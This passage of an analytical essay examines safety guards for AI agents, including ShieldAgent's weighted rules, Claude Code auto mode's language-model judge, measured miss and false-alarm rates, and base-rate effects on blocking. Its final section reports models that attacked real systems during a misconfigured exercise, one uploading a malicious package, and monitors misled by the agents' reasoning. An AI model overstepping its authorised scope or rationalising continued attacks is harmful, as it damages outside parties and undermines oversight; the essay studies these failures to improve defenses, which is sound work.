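P(w) = (1/Z) exp(sum of θᵣ over the rules that w satisfies),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent compares the situation in which the agent deletes the list with the same situation without the deletion, and allows the action if

P(deleting) − P(not deleting) ≥ ε,

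where ε is a threshold that the user can set.

Suppose a single rule applies with weight 2, ε is −0.1, and the only two situations are deleting the list and leaving it alone. If the list is confidential and the user has no authorisation, deleting it breaks the rule and leaving it alone does not. Deleting it then has probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12, and leaving it alone has probability 0.88. The difference is −0.76, which is below ε, so ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the user has authorisation, both situations satisfy the rule, the difference is 0, and ShieldAgent allows the deletion.

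If the weight were only 0.1, however, the difference for the unauthorised deletion would be −0.05, and ShieldAgent would allow the deletion despite the violation. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing every rule absolutely could cause many false alarms. A reader therefore has to check a rule's weight as well as its text to tell whether ShieldAgent will enforce it.

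The table shows where each system relies on a language model.

| Step | AgentSpec, payment | ShieldAgent, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | A person or a language model | GPT-4o, from a policy document |
| Establishing the facts | Code | Mostly language models, with tools |
| Checking the rule | Code | Code |
| Deciding what to do | Code, then the user | Code, with learned weights |
| Explaining the decision | The rule itself | The violated rule and generated text |

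Chen and colleagues call the third step formal verification. Its guarantee, like that of Sarmiento and colleagues' logic program for causes, does not cover whether the supplied facts are correct.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents, pairing each safe run with an unsafe one in which an attack had led the agent to break a policy. They compared ShieldAgent with three other guards that had the same policies. In the first, GPT-4o read the whole policy and gave a verdict, and in the second, it considered each rule separately. The third was GuardAgent, an earlier system in which a language model writes code to check a request.

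The paper reports accuracy and false alarms. Because half the runs are unsafe, the miss rate follows from them:

miss rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false-alarm rate.

For ShieldAgent, this is 2 × 0.09 − 0.048, or about 13%. The table averages the results over two kinds of attack. The last column gives the share of violated rules that the guard identified, as a measure of the quality of its reason.

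| Guard | Misses | False alarms | Violated rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy | 44% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, rule by rule | 20% | 17% | 72% |
| GuardAgent | 21% | 13% | 63% |
| ShieldAgent | 13% | 5% | 90% |

Given the whole policy, GPT-4o caught 56% of the unsafe runs but identified only 32% of the violated rules, so many of its correct verdicts must have come with a wrong or incomplete reason. An auditor who checked only the verdicts would miss this. Considering each rule separately made the reasons much better, but each extra question could raise another false alarm. ShieldAgent did better on all three measures, but it needed about ten calls to GPT-4o and half a minute per run, compared with one call and six seconds for the simplest guard.

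The test does not show whether ShieldAgent's rules cover the whole policy, because the researchers designed the attacks to break policies that had already been extracted. A policy that the extraction missed could not lower ShieldAgent's score. The researchers also write, in the caption of an appendix table on another benchmark, that the numbers "have been slightly perturbed", by 0.1 in alternating directions, and do not explain why. This is odd, though a change that small would not affect the comparison.

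ShieldAgent improved working agents less than its accuracy suggests. When it checked each step a web agent took and gave the agent feedback, the share of successful GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51%. This was better than any other guard in the test, but nearly half of the successful tasks still broke a policy.

### Approval by a language model alone

In the most widely used guards of this kind, a language model decides whether an action may run. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for approval before running most commands. In *auto mode*, a second language model approves or blocks the commands instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this mode works.

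Fixed code first lets through actions that can do little damage, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. The second model judges the rest. Its instructions contain more than 20 rules in English about what to block, a few exceptions, and guidance on what counts as the user's permission. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about actions the first pass flags. The rules are written down, as in AgentSpec, but a language model decides what the facts are and whether a rule applies.

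Suppose a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent is about to delete branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. The judge should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. AgentSpec would block it only if somebody had written a condition for it in advance. The main argument for using a language model is that it can handle requests nobody anticipated.

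Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The judge missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, not permission to overwrite the shared history.

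*StepGuard* (2026) classified 575 errors made by another trained guard. Of the 307 false alarms, 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 26% were cases where the agent safely handled something suspicious. The 268 misses had more varied causes. The most common, at 20%, was failing to recognise malicious intent. Misunderstanding a tool, misjudging authorisation or privacy, and overlooking a risk that built up over several steps each accounted for 17.5%.

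### When the rule is missing from the request

Independent tests of auto mode found far more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. This was partly because fixed code let 93 of the 253 actions through before they reached the language-model judge. Among the actions that did reach the judge, the miss rate was 70%.

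Yang, Zhou and colleagues explain much of the difference from Anthropic's figures in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The judges approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-bounds actions. But 132 of these 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files, while the benchmark's answer key permits deleting only that user's own files.

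The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating whose objects the agent could change and in which part of the system, and had the same judges reconsider the same actions.

| Agent | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

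Misses and false alarms both fell because the judges now had the rule they had been guessing at. Usually a guard can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms. Using a stronger model did not reduce both. One stronger model seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. It also blocked many more permitted actions.

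The "before" figures therefore overstate how badly the judges reason, since the judges could not apply rules they had not been given. The figures are still a fair warning to users, whose requests often leave such rules out. The judges are also inconsistent. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's judge made 13, 10 and 16 misses in three rounds. The "after" figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. A real user might state the limits incompletely or incorrectly.

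Some of the remaining misses came from a lack of information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier command. The judges in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not read such output. Anthropic leaves it out because it may contain hostile text, and because including it along with the agent's own messages made the judge less accurate on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure. The models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they had the rule but not the output, and 4% when they had both. Giving them the output without the rule did not reduce misses overall.

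Codex's judge had a different problem, in that it sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, then gives a verdict. In one round with the added sentences, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating but approved 16 of those 76, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. If code had blocked every action with a low authorisation rating, the number of wrongly approved actions would have fallen from 22 to 6. Similarly, in HCR-Reasoner, language models made better causal judgements when a fixed algorithm turned their answers into a verdict. Blocking every action with a low rating might also block more permitted actions, but the published ratings do not show whether it would.

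When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentences stating the limits, none proposed a forbidden action. In practice, most of the benefit may therefore come from telling the agent the rule, with the guard as a backup.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A guard with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 90% of the harmful actions and stops 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

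- 100 are harmful, and the guard stops 90 of them;
- 99,900 are good, and the guard stops 1,998 of them.

Only 90 of the 2,088 blocks are right, or about 4%. In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of these that the guard catches, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are right is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

Results from a test in which half the cases are unsafe can mislead, because unsafe cases may be much rarer in real use. In ShieldAgent's test, about 95% of its alarms were right. If only 1 run in 1,000 were unsafe and its error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% would be right. For real actions, Anthropic reported that 83% of harmful ones were caught, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At those rates, about 17% of blocks would be right if 1 action in 1,000 were harmful. With the same share of harmful actions, a guard that catches 90% of them would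 need a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for half of its blocks to be right. The 1-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the actual share will differ between agents and users.

Whether a wrong block matters depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent learns why the judge blocked an action and usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic says that a false alarm typically leads to one retry. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

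Wrong blocks are more harmful if each one leads to a question for the user, as in AgentSpec's payment rule. A user who sees 25 questions for every real danger will probably get used to approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

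The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that asking a person about every action is a weak check. It does not show how well people would do if they saw only a few requests a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

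### A correct rule applied to the wrong facts

If ShieldAgent misclassifies a confidential customer list as ordinary data, deleting the list satisfies the rule and goes ahead, even though the rule and the code that checks it are both correct.

A more serious example comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. Four of its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it, so the models could reach the real internet. A rule such as "attack only the systems in the exercise" would have been correct, but the models were wrong about which systems those were.

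The three models were wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It mostly described its environment as an elaborate simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. A research model decided it was on a copy of the entire internet, and stopped its attack when it realised it was not.

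For Opus 4.7, the mistaken belief seems to have mattered a lot. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The evidence about Mythos 5 is less clear. When other copies of the model were shown the results of its commands one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. Evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to say that this was possible, but did not significantly change what it did. It always abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and has some doubt that its stated belief was entirely genuine.

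A guard that takes its facts from the agent can repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic tested an internal monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning is not always better, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had identified the harm in its reasoning.

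Auto mode, whose judge does not read the agent's reasoning, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's case looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the judge is instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises. That exception is sensible, but here the judge seems to have applied it to an attack on real systems.

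Taking the facts from code instead of a language model would not have been enough either, because a condition that looked up whether the exercise had internet access could have returned the same wrong answer as the instructions. A safer condition would compare each target's address with a list of the exercise's own machines. This check depends on neither the internet setting nor the agent's beliefs. None of the instructions in the four incidents listed the systems that were in bounds, so somebody would first have had to write that list. It would need addresses because a list of names could have matched the real company that Opus 4.7 attacked, just as a check on first names would let money go to the wrong Bob.
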